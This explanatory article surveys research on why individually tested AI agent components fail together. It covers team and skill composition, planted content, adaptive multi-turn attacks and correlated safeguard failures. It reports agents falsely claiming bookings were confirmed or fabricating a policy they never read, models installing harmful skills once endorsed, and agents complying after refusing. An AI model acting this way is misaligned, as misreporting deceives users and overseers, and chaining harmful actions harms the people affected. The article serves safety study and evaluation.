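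Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap. On the news task they account for only 16%. Teams on that task rarely noticed any harm in the first place, doing so in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on sepsis.

The 84% doesn't prove causation, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but couldn't assign the behaviours, which might occur alongside something else that makes a run safer. The model that labelled the runs was also given each run's final score, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

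The experiments with changes to the team are stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled those changes directly. The change that helped most reliably was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer safety lead, with permission to edit anyone's files. This raised the team's score on sepsis by 32 points, which put it above the single agent, and recovered about 8 of the 12 points that teams had lost on news. Adding a group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

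These results differ from the experiments with updates because nobody tested the eight modules separately and passed them. The single agent hadn't been certified as safe either; it was one decision-maker that could see the whole problem. The two goals also conflicted, so a team with a lower safety score usually saved money. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a different choice between safety and saving money, though that choice is hard to defend when the instructions described a missed case of sepsis as fatal.

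### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share something, such as a calendar, a computing budget or a restaurant order. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everybody, using five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The teams got worse overall results in all four settings.

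In the shared orders and bookings, each scenario included one request that the group should respect. Claude Opus 5 respected it in 88% of runs as a coordinator but in only 44% when each user had a separate agent that could message the others. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Nine of the 25 scenarios involved someone's safety, such as a person who had to eat early because of medication, and the coordinator also did better on those.

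In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed it. But in only 47% to 67% of those runs was the request in that agent's context when it acted. Messages arrived separately, and the agent often went ahead before reading them. The agent respected the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it was in context, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

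This is a failure of state, as in the office assistant example. An agent that always respects a dietary request in its context would pass a component test that puts the request there, but it could still order the wrong meal for the group.

Paliskara and colleagues tried a simple fix that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. When they repeated the failed runs with this fix, Opus 5 respected the request in 73% of the reruns and Sonnet 5 in 62%.

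Part of that improvement is luck. All these runs had failed before, but when Paliskara and colleagues reran them without changing anything, Opus 5 succeeded in 45.5% and Sonnet 5 in 30.3%. Cases chosen because they failed will look better the next time, just as cases chosen because they passed will look worse. The unchanged reruns separate the effect of luck from that of the block, and runs with the block still succeeded much more often. The experiments with self-updating agents had no such reruns.

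Changes that helped in one setting often didn't help in another. When teams shared a computing budget, putting one agent in charge improved results at every team size. For group orders, it did about as well as trying again. In the hardest software-release scenario, it made results worse. Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of the best possible result without a leader and 38% with one, but 95% with a leader when every agent, including the leader, also had information about which changes had priority.

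Most of these scenarios measure how well a group is served, not whether anyone is harmed. The coordinator also has an advantage that has little to do with safety, because it receives every user's request directly and so can't miss any messages. The results therefore support the claim that splitting up a task loses information more than the claim that individually safe agents become dangerous together.

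### Why there is no overall rate

Averaging these figures would not give a meaningful rate because they measure different things. The 18.2% for skills is the share of scanner matches that a person found plausible. The 14.0% on AgentDojo is the share of cases in which the agent actually broke a rule, counting only cases where it had already passed three runs. The same 22 failures are 3.7% of all the cases tried. The figures for teams are differences between two scores, not failure rates. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that learn from experience. For example, a rate for harmful memories needs a different denominator from a rate for wrongly chosen tools.

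Pooling doesn't work even within a single study, because the pooled rate depends on how many cases each experiment contributes. The three two-update experiments had 43 failures in 1,411 eligible cases, or 3.0%. But 88% of those cases come from Agent Security Bench, whose design produced more of them. If Zhang, Liu and colleagues had written 600 versions of the refund request instead of 60, and the same agent with the same updates had failed at the same rate, the pooled figure would have been 8.5%.

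To make a forecast for a particular agent from any of these rates, a developer would need to know how often the agent encounters each kind of case when deployed. None of these experiments measured that.

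## Does an earlier step change how safe the next one is?

For Parrondo's arithmetic to apply to an agent, what one step leaves behind must change how much harm a later step does. (That alone isn't enough, because at least one component must also do net harm in some state the agent reaches.)

A step can change the agent's environment. Once the settings editor has opened the drafts folder, the publisher can access it however the model behaves, and a tester can recreate this by opening the folder by hand. A step can also add text to the model's context, which may change what the model chooses to do even if every file and permission stays the same. The line about the legal department in the reader's summary could have this effect. This kind of change is harder to recreate because the tester has to guess which sentences will influence a particular model.

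Xie and colleagues split the risk of a sequence into the probability that the agent takes it and the probability that it then ends in harm. The reassuring line makes the agent more likely to publish, and the open folder makes publishing more likely to end in harm.

### One skill finds the target and another acts on it

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues released SCR-Bench (SCR stands for "skill composition risk"), a set of three experiments on skills used in sequence. The experiment on what they call capability flow has 150 cases. Each pairs a skill that only looks things up with one that changes something, such as access permissions, network settings or scheduled tasks. Nine models attempted every case five times in each condition. A run counted as harmful only if the agent used the first skill to find a specific target and the second to change that target.

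No runs were harmful with the lookup skill alone, 1.4% were harmful with the acting skill alone, and 33.6% were harmful with both. The 33.6% is an average over models with very different rates: 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 75.5% for MiniMax-M2.7 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. The two Opus models did no more harm with both skills than with the acting skill alone.

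Those runs used ordinary task language that didn't tell the agent to chain the skills into something harmful. When Xie and colleagues did tell the agent to find a target and act on it, the average rose only to 35.9%, so the models that complete such chains evidently do so with little prompting.

The near-zero rates for single skills are less informative than they look, because the scoring rule almost guarantees low rates. An agent that can only look things up can't change anything, and an agent without the lookup skill has no discovered target to change. The experiment confirms that this harm needs both skills, like the forbidden capability in Spera's smallest example, and measures how often models carry it out. It doesn't show that looking something up made a model less careful afterwards. Testing that would require a condition, missing from the experiment's five, in which the agent has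 only the acting skill and the request names the target. If the agent did harm as often in that condition as it does with both skills, the harm would depend on having the information rather than on the earlier step of looking it up.

### One step vouches for the next

The trust-transfer experiment is better evidence that an earlier step can change a model's behaviour. Xie and colleagues asked five models to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace, with 401 trials per model in each condition. The models installed the skill in 1.1% of trials when the request came without an endorsement, and in 83.9% when a review skill had already endorsed it.

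The simulated world was identical in both conditions except for the text the model had read. The models also had a real decision to make, whereas those in the earlier control by Wang, Qian and colleagues were given only descriptions of skills and no tools to use.

It's less clear that the parts were safe to begin with. A review skill that approves harmful software has failed at its job, and a test that gave it harmful software to review could have caught this. The installing model then did roughly what an employee would do after the security team approved a program. The experiment does show that most of these models did little independent checking once a review existed.

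The third experiment, on authorization confusion, tested how often ten models approved risky requests, using 118 cases in areas such as finance, privacy and hiring. Xie and colleagues varied what the models read before deciding. The models approved 15.7% of the risky requests after reading unrelated text, 27.0% after reading an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% after reading the output of an advisory skill that gave a strong assessment but no formal approval.

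No other skill had run in the 27.0% condition, so more than half of the total rise came from relevant background text. The paper's abstract reports a 71.8% increase in risky approvals, but this is the relative rise from 15.7% to 27.0%, so it doesn't measure the effect of composition. Only the further rise from 27.0% to 34.0% might come from an earlier skill.

A smaller set of 52 cases included an advisory skill that reported only plain findings. The approval rate for risky requests was 14.6% with unrelated text, 35.1% with the task description, 18.4% with the plain findings and 39.6% with the strong assessment. Plain findings therefore raised approvals only slightly on average, and Kimi-K2 accounts for most of that rise. Four of the ten models approved fewer risky requests after reading the findings than after reading unrelated text. An earlier step can apparently make a later one safer too,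 and its wording may determine whether it makes the later step more or less safe.

Five models took part in all three experiments.

| Model | Harmful runs with both skills | Harmful installations after an endorsement | Risky approvals: unrelated text → strong assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% → 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% → 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% → 7.3% |
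| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% → 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% → 47.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a harmful chain when given both skills and ordinary task language, but it installed the harmful skill every time an endorsement came first. GPT-5.4 almost always trusted an endorsement but became slightly stricter about approvals after reading a strong assessment. A developer who checked a model for one kind of dependence on earlier steps would know very little about the others.

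All the files, services, marketplaces and approvals in SCR-Bench are simulated, and Xie and colleagues chose the cases to bring out these three mechanisms. The rates measure how models respond in such situations, not how often the situations arise in ordinary use. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that real systems also have policies and safeguards that the simulations leave out.

### Routine work with no attacker

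The AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore studied more ordinary situations. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports how three unnamed models handled 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees or answering a customer about a late delivery. Each institute built its own test environment and planned ten runs per task and model, for a total of 720 across both institutes. Nobody tried to hijack the agents, although one simulated customer was pushy.

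One task was to write articles for a public help centre using customer support records, an internal wiki and product information. In the Korean institute's runs, Model A met 100% of the criteria for doing the task correctly but only 58.3% of the criteria for handling data safely. Model B met 100% and 96.7%. These figures are shares of criteria met, not shares of runs that were safe. In a typical failure, the agent included customer information in the public text without anonymising it.

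This closely resembles the case of the office assistant that published the payroll. The agents generally recognized obvious secrets, such as passwords and access keys, as sensitive, so they would probably have passed a component test that planted a fake password in a draft.

But the test had no condition in which a model received the same documents all at once, with no earlier steps. Model A might leak customer details just as often in that condition, because it doesn't treat them as private. The 58.3% is good evidence that a competent agent can do harm during normal work, but it provides little evidence about whether the steps before publication contributed.

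Records of individual runs show more of what carries over from step to step. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked the payment button and waited, but didn't check the page again. It then said it could see a message confirming the payment, although the page still showed the payment form. After another click, it said it could see the reservation details, which had never appeared either. It then created two calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status, and told the user that everything was booked.

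The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), an account of an earlier round, describes a similar case. An agent got an error when it tried to open the company's data-sharing policy. It said it had read the policy, then made one up and followed it.

In both runs, the model's context no longer matched the world. It is correct to create calendar events after a booking and to follow the policy after reading it. A component test of either step would supply a real booking or a real policy, and the agent would pass. These are single cases, so they show that a false statement can carry over into later steps, but not how often this happens.

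An early failure can also make a run look safer than it is. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues therefore left out any safety criterion whose step the agent never reached. In the Korean institute's runs of its own six tasks, Model C never reached the relevant step for 19.1% of its safety criteria. In the earlier round, the figure for the weakest model was 82%. The remaining scores are approximate because another model did the grading. When people at the institutes rechecked a tenth of the runs in the earlier round, they disagreed with the grading model on 18% of the safety judgments.

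*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also studies failures without an attacker, but it tests whether a model reading a finished run can spot what went wrong. Its 596 runs average 24 steps. Most began as harmless runs that a model had written, and the researchers then inserted one to three failures into each. In one run, the agent fails to look up a hotel's address and then gives the user an address anyway. Because the researchers inserted most of the failures themselves, the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm.

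It does suggest that a bad step is hard to recognize before its consequences appear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones when it read complete runs. When each unsafe run stopped right after its first risky action, the score fell to 64, mainly because the model called too many unsafe runs safe. Part of the drop may come from the two sets having different proportions of safe runs. Since a model looking for mistakes often misses them at this point, an agent in the middle of its task seems likely to build on them.

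### A record of bad decisions

Agents also read a record of their earlier actions. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tests whether past misconduct leads to more of it by giving 17 models 100 short scenarios. Each scenario lists three harmful decisions already taken and offers four next actions, two harmful and two safe. In one, a student has joined a chat for leaked exam material, bought some and planned their revision around it. One option is to tell the instructor, and another is to carry on quietly.

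With a neutral instruction to pick an action, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful one. After Rodríguez Salgado added one sentence requiring them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose a harmful action in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

The sentence had this effect only when the history included harmful decisions. When all three past decisions were safe, no model chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time. With the sentence in place, models differed widely in how many harmful past decisions it took to change their choices. One out of three raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of harmful choices from 4% to 100%. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at 3% or below after one and rose to 76% after two.

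The added sentence created this strong dependence on earlier steps. It instructed the models in a way that made the history relevant, and without it the four leading models ignored the history completely. The risk is that a developer might add such a sentence for good reasons, since an agent that keeps changing its approach is annoying to work with. The sentence would look harmless in tests that start from an empty history.

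Some models picked harmful actions even under the neutral instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. Rodríguez Salgado varied the history only with the consistency sentence present, so there is no neutral-instruction result with a clean history to show whether these models were continuing an earlier course of action. Relabelling the four options also reduced Gemini's rate from 76% to 47%, so some of the original figure reflects a preference for certain positions in the list.

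The models also hadn't made the earlier decisions themselves. They read a description of those decisions and then made one choice, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. An agent that has spent an hour on a task, with its own reasoning in its context, could be more likely to stick to its course or quicker to notice that it has gone wrong.

### More turns or riskier turns?

An agent has more chances to do harm in a longer run, so failures can accumulate even if no step makes the next one riskier. This makes experiments on long runs harder to interpret.

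The benchmark *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, September 2026) tested 13 models in simulated workplaces where files, permissions and approvals persist. Most runs involve an adversary, often a simulated user who tries to get the agent to break a rule and adapts to its replies. Asif and colleagues also limited the same test cases to one, four or eight turns and compared them with full runs, which average about 15 turns.

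| Model | Unsafe after 1 turn | After 4 turns | After 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

A test that stopped after one turn would have missed most of these failures. But the table doesn't show that earlier turns made later ones more dangerous. If every turn carried the same independent 18% risk as the first, Mistral Large 3 would have failed in 55% of cases by turn four and 80% by turn eight. Its actual rates were 35% and 47%. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed much less often than we would expect from repetition alone.

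That doesn't mean the agents grew more careful. Some test cases are probably much easier to fail than others, and once an agent has failed those, the remaining cases are the ones in which it tends to resist the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, failed only on later turns. Those turns were riskier for it, but many of the attacks open with harmless requests by design.

Asif and colleagues also looked closely at 16 unsafe runs. None had failed by turn four, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. Failures came far later in these runs than in the table, where half of GPT-4o's failures had happened by turn four, but 16 runs are too few to outweigh the table.

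A model that refuses a request can still carry it out later in a long exchange. Of the adversarial runs in which GPT-4o at first refused the critical request, 27% still ended with the prohibited action. The figure was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. A component test that stops at the first refusal would count all these runs as passes.

Persistence again explains part of the result. When Asif and colleagues ran the same cases repeatedly from the beginning, GPT-4o failed 23% of them in one run and 51% at least once in ten runs. Nothing carries over between separate runs, so earlier runs can't have made later ones less safe. The adversary's ability to adapt also matters. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 22% when the simulated user could see the agent's replies and 11% when it couldn't. An ordinary colleague has no reason to keep rephrasing a request until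 the agent complies, so these rates shouldn't be applied to everyday work.

One comparison in *BLINDSPOT* comes close to separating the effect of changes in the world from the effect of changes in the context. Asif and colleagues repeated suitable test cases with the same conversation and policies, but without carrying the effects of the agent's actions from turn to turn. The unsafe rate was lower for every model, and the average across all 13 was 15.6%, compared with 22.2% when actions had lasting effects. The difference was one percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model, and 14 points for Mistral Large 3.

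So lasting changes in the world seem to add risk, although some of the difference may come from harms that can't happen when nothing persists. The remaining 15.6% includes cases in which the agent would have agreed to the request as its first step, so it doesn't measure the effect of context alone either.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst models in *BLINDSPOT* but among the most resistant to the consistency sentence in Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, where it chose a harmful action in only 14% of scenarios. Giving in to a persistent user and continuing a bad course of action when told to therefore appear to be separate weaknesses, much like those in SCR-Bench.

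### What happens between distant steps

Even 15 turns is short for some current agents. Runs in ATBench-Pro, a collection of 1,000 from November 2026, average 49 tool calls and about 57,500 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read). *AgentDoG2* (2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory paper that introduces the collection, describes problems that could hardly occur in shorter tests.

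During a long run, an agent may receive permission for something and use it much later, after the permission has expired or the situation has changed. Agents also condense their notes to save space. If a summary records that a transfer "was approved" but leaves out that only the person requesting it had said so, a later step may treat the claim as a real approval, even if the model reasons correctly from the summary.

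Some duties begin only after a step has succeeded. An agent that gives a contractor temporary access to a folder has to remove that access when the work is done. If it doesn't, the harm comes from the missing step. Separate tests of the components that grant and remove access would find nothing wrong.

Like HINTBench, ATBench-Pro tests how well models detect problems in finished runs. Its runs are synthetic too, so it can't show how often real agents forget such duties or rely on expired permissions.

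### The same steps in another order

Most of these experiments add to or replace what comes before a step, so they can show that context or lasting state matters. To show that order matters, researchers would have to run the same steps in a different order.

In the earlier office example, when logging starts out brief, running the troubleshooter and then the log publisher loses the staff a net nine minutes, while running the publisher first saves them three. Both runs contain the same two steps, so a test that recorded only which components had been active would not distinguish them.

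As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a real agent through the same steps in both orders from the same starting state. Reversing the sequences in SCR-Bench wouldn't reveal much, because a review that arrives after the installation can't influence it, and an agent can't act on a target it hasn't found. Order matters there only in that information has to arrive before anyone can use it. In Parrondo's games, by contrast, either game can be played at any point, and ABB still earns more than three times as much as AAB.

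In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, the histories with one harmful decision place it last, after two safe ones. A version with the harmful decision first would have partly tested whether models respond to how much misconduct the record contains or to how recent it is.

The closest available evidence is about the order in which a model reads things. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) studied Agent Security Bench, which also supplied many of the cases in the experiments on self-updating agents. Each of its 400 test cases gives an agent two ordinary tools and one that serves an attacker. A random setting in the test software, unrelated to safety, affects where the attacker's tool appears in the list. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, changing this setting reversed the result in 59 of the 400 cases. Most of these reversals cancelled out in the totals,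 so across seven models the overall success rate of the attacks moved by at most five percentage points. But putting the attacker's tool first in the list instead of last raised that rate by up to 19 points.

Bounite and Iklassov also tested seven models as judges that decide whether an agent may go ahead with a proposed action. For each of 98 actions, the judges received the same evidence in different orders. Six of the seven changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of the actions. The most stable, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%.

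An agent usually adds the result of each step to its context, so swapping two steps also changes the order in which the model reads their results. If agents resemble these judges, two orders that leave the same files and permissions could still lead to different decisions at the next step.

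## How wrong are forecasts built from separate test results?

Developers often have to decide whether to release an agent when they have test results only for its components. Suppose a typical run takes 50 steps and every component has passed its test. A forecast for whole runs can still be badly wrong because the tests were too short, because failures tend to happen in the same runs, or because the components operate in a different state in use than in testing. Running the same tests for longer fixes only the first problem.

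### Small risks add up

Even if the steps are independent and the tests match real use, components that did no harm in testing may still be likely to do harm over a long run. A component that did no harm in 100 trials could still have a harm rate of almost 3%. If each step in a 50-step run carries a 3% risk, the chance of harm at least once is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%.

That is the pessimistic end of the range consistent with the test result. A component with a harm rate of 0.1% would probably pass 100 trials too, and 50 steps at that rate would cause harm in only about 5% of runs. So 100 harmless trials hardly narrow down the risk of a 50-step run.

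The worst case is milder when several components share the steps. Suppose five components take ten steps each, and each did no harm in 100 trials. If all five had a harm rate of 3%, then 78% of runs would again be harmful, but they would almost certainly have caused harm at least once in their 500 combined trials. By the same 5% standard, the highest rates still plausible would make about 26% of runs harmful.

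### Failures in the same runs

Now suppose we know that every step has exactly a 1% chance of causing harm. If the steps are independent, 39.5% of 50-step runs cause harm at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If all the harm comes from a misread instruction that makes every step harmful in one run out of a hundred, only 1% of runs cause harm. If no run contains more than one harmful step, 50% of runs cause harm.

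Whatever the pattern, the share of harmful runs is at least the highest rate of any single step and at most the sum of all the rates. Multiplying gives an estimate near the top of that range. In this example, the estimate can be almost forty times too high but at most about a fifth too low.

The average number of failures per run is one half in all three cases, so the clustering does not change the average for harms that benefits can offset, such as minutes of wasted time. It does matter for harms like the payroll leak, where the concern is whether any failure happens.

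*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.298 between errors at different steps, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means they always occur together. If two steps each fail 5% of the time, this correlation lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.3%, but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%.

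A harmful action gets past a set of safety checks only if every check misses it, so what matters is the chance that they all fail at once. Assuming that the checks fail independently makes the forecast of that chance too optimistic, as with Ariane 5's two guidance computers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together.

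### Do safety checks fail together?

Some forecasts built from separate test results are very wrong. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes two agents that sort cases by urgency. Each was wrong on between 19% and 20% of 82,332 test cases. If their errors had been independent, both agents would have been wrong on 3.8% of the cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. Among the cases that the system handled without human review, it underestimated the danger in 1,793. The two agents had agreed on 91% of those, so a rule that called in a person whenever they disagreed would have missed that 91%.

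*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent layers. This number is ln P / ln g, where P is the share of cases that all the layers miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the triage agents it is about 1.2, so the second agent added roughly a fifth of what an independent one would have.

The cause of a correlation is harder to establish. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured agreement of 0.31 among seven safeguards, where independent failures would give 0. However, a fixed set of harmful requests produces that much agreement even without safeguards, presumably because some requests are harder for models to refuse than others. Multiplying the seven failure rates would be wrong whether the agreement comes from the safeguards or the requests. But if it comes from the requests, replacing one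 safeguard with a different kind might help less than expected, because the same requests would still be hard to refuse.

A pair of models also doesn't have a single correlation that holds for every type of fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that when one model checks another's code, the two could make independent mistakes on memory errors but share mistakes about who has permission to do what. It recommends measuring the correlation separately for each type of fault, and again whenever either model changes.

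Dung and Mai tried to predict which protections would fail together by assessing which of seven AI safety methods might be defeated by each of seven conditions. Three methods that fit easily into current training, including learning from human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Two others clearly shared only one, which is that a model might behave well in training and differently elsewhere. One of these two methods has AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and the other adjusts a model's internal representations. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, so it's better for choosing which correlations to measure than for estimating their size.

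### A state that the tests didn't cover

Correlation can't explain a harm rate higher than the sum of the separate rates. When Xie and colleagues paired a lookup skill with an acting skill, 33.6% of runs with both were harmful, although the separate harm rates add up to 1.4%. If each skill had behaved as it did alone, at most 1.4% of those runs could have been harmful, however their failures overlapped.

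Chance isn't a plausible explanation either, because each figure comes from 6,750 runs. Each model had 750 runs, and the forecast was about 10 harmful runs per model, while the actual average was about 250.

| Model | Forecast from the skills alone | Measured with both skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
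| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |

The forecasts were accurate for the two Opus models and fairly close for GPT-5.4. For the other six models, they were too low by a factor of about 20 or more. The forecasts also ranked the models incorrectly. GLM-5 had the lowest forecast but did harm in a quarter of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had the same forecast but their actual rates of harm were at opposite ends of the range.

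A careful forecaster wouldn't have relied on these single-skill results, because the scoring rule kept them near zero. But to see that, the forecaster would need some knowledge of how the skills fit together, which the test results don't include.

### Do long tasks fail at a constant rate?

If a component's failure rate stayed the same from step to step, an agent's success rate would fall predictably as tasks got longer. The best data on this come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and records how often agents succeed. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

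Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord reasoned that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This model applies the independence assumption to ability, and it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

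The assumption of a constant failure rate fits less well at high success rates. Under it, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be only a sixth to a quarter of that horizon. Agents therefore failed at short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts.

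In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that has an extra parameter, k. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and changed little as models improved.

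The difference is large at the very high reliability people want for safety. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a constant failure rate, it should succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take a person up to 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, that limit drops to 3 seconds. METR's own curve, which fits slightly better than Hamilton's, puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher than Hamilton's does. Ord concludes that such figures are "deeply uncertain".

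But the curve can fall even if agents don't become more reliable during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half have 10%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average risk is about 2.2%, although no task has become easier. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture like this can produce the kind of curve that people had interpreted as a falling failure rate.

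METR's tasks vary widely in how often an agent succeeds on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and always failed on another third. If its success rate averages 50% on the remaining third, it would succeed twice in a row on the same task at least about 42% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent with a 50% success rate on every task.

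Zhao used repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task, and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during tasks. In the newer of METR's two public data sets, the main analysis pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten leading models. But when Zhao dropped tasks with estimated human completion times and kept only those on which METR had timed people, the analysis pointed to a rising rate for none of the ten. So the newer data don't settle whether the rate rises, and they give no good evidence that it falls.

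All these estimates also assume that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The small model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains, eight times each as a 24-step version and eight times each as a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but 573 of 800 of the long one.

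Someone who had tested only the short chains would square 87% and forecast that 76% of runs would get all 48 steps right. Zhao's figures imply that at most about 22% did. In a later experiment, Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task with the correct starting number, and its error rate dropped back to about the level for short chains. The model could do either half alone but did much worse when it had to do both in one run.

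The longer list of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference on the first 24 steps. Those steps were identical and no errors came before them, but the model's context was different. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the opening steps of longer chains, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that drop. Both are open models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents.

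Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that a constant failure rate can fit overall results well and still be wrong about what happens inside a run. In tests of nine mostly older models on artificial tasks, a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. On a task that required following a hidden chain of links by calling a tool, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links and 87% of the time with eight. Squaring 87% gives a forecast of about 75% for sixteen links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. The rates seem to come from only about 15 runs each, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

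Averaging over tasks before multiplying can cause the opposite error and make the forecast too low. Mittal gives an average reliability of 61% per step and projects a 42% success rate over eight steps, but 0.61 to the power of 8 is only about 2%. Mittal may have projected each model and task separately and then averaged the results. That method would be better because it accounts for models that rarely fail on a task, which keep the average up.

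### Twenty pairings of model and software

These curves measure whether agents finish their tasks, but an agent can do harm while finishing one. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (*AGENTS4D*, July 2026) ran agents on office-style tasks with harmful content planted in places such as files, web pages, skills or stored memories. The agents acted unsafely in 68% of the 6,560 runs, and they still completed the task in 97% of those unsafe runs.

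Zhou and colleagues combined five models with four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and permissions. The table shows the share of unsafe runs for each pairing. It leaves out runs with unclear results and safe runs in which the agent may never have come across the planted content.

| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
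| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0% | 82.7% | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 64.7% | 61.4% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 58.1% | 58.0% | 60.8% | 63.9% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how the model and harness work together rather than on either one alone. This is clearly right for the harness. Averaged over the five models, every harness has an unsafe rate between 73% and 78%, so knowing only the harness is almost no help in predicting how unsafe an agent will be.

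Knowing the model helps predict the rate much more than their conclusion implies. Each model's average is within six percentage points of its result with every harness. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest rate with all four harnesses, so a developer could have picked the safest of these models by testing them with any one harness.

The developer couldn't have predicted what changing the harness would do, though. Moving from OpenClaw to Codex raised the unsafe rate by less than one point for GPT-5.5 and by about 11 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding GPT-5.5's increase to DeepSeek's result with OpenClaw gives a forecast of 83.5% for DeepSeek with Codex, about ten points too low. (Each pairing ran each of the 328 cases only once, so differences of two or three points may be chance.)

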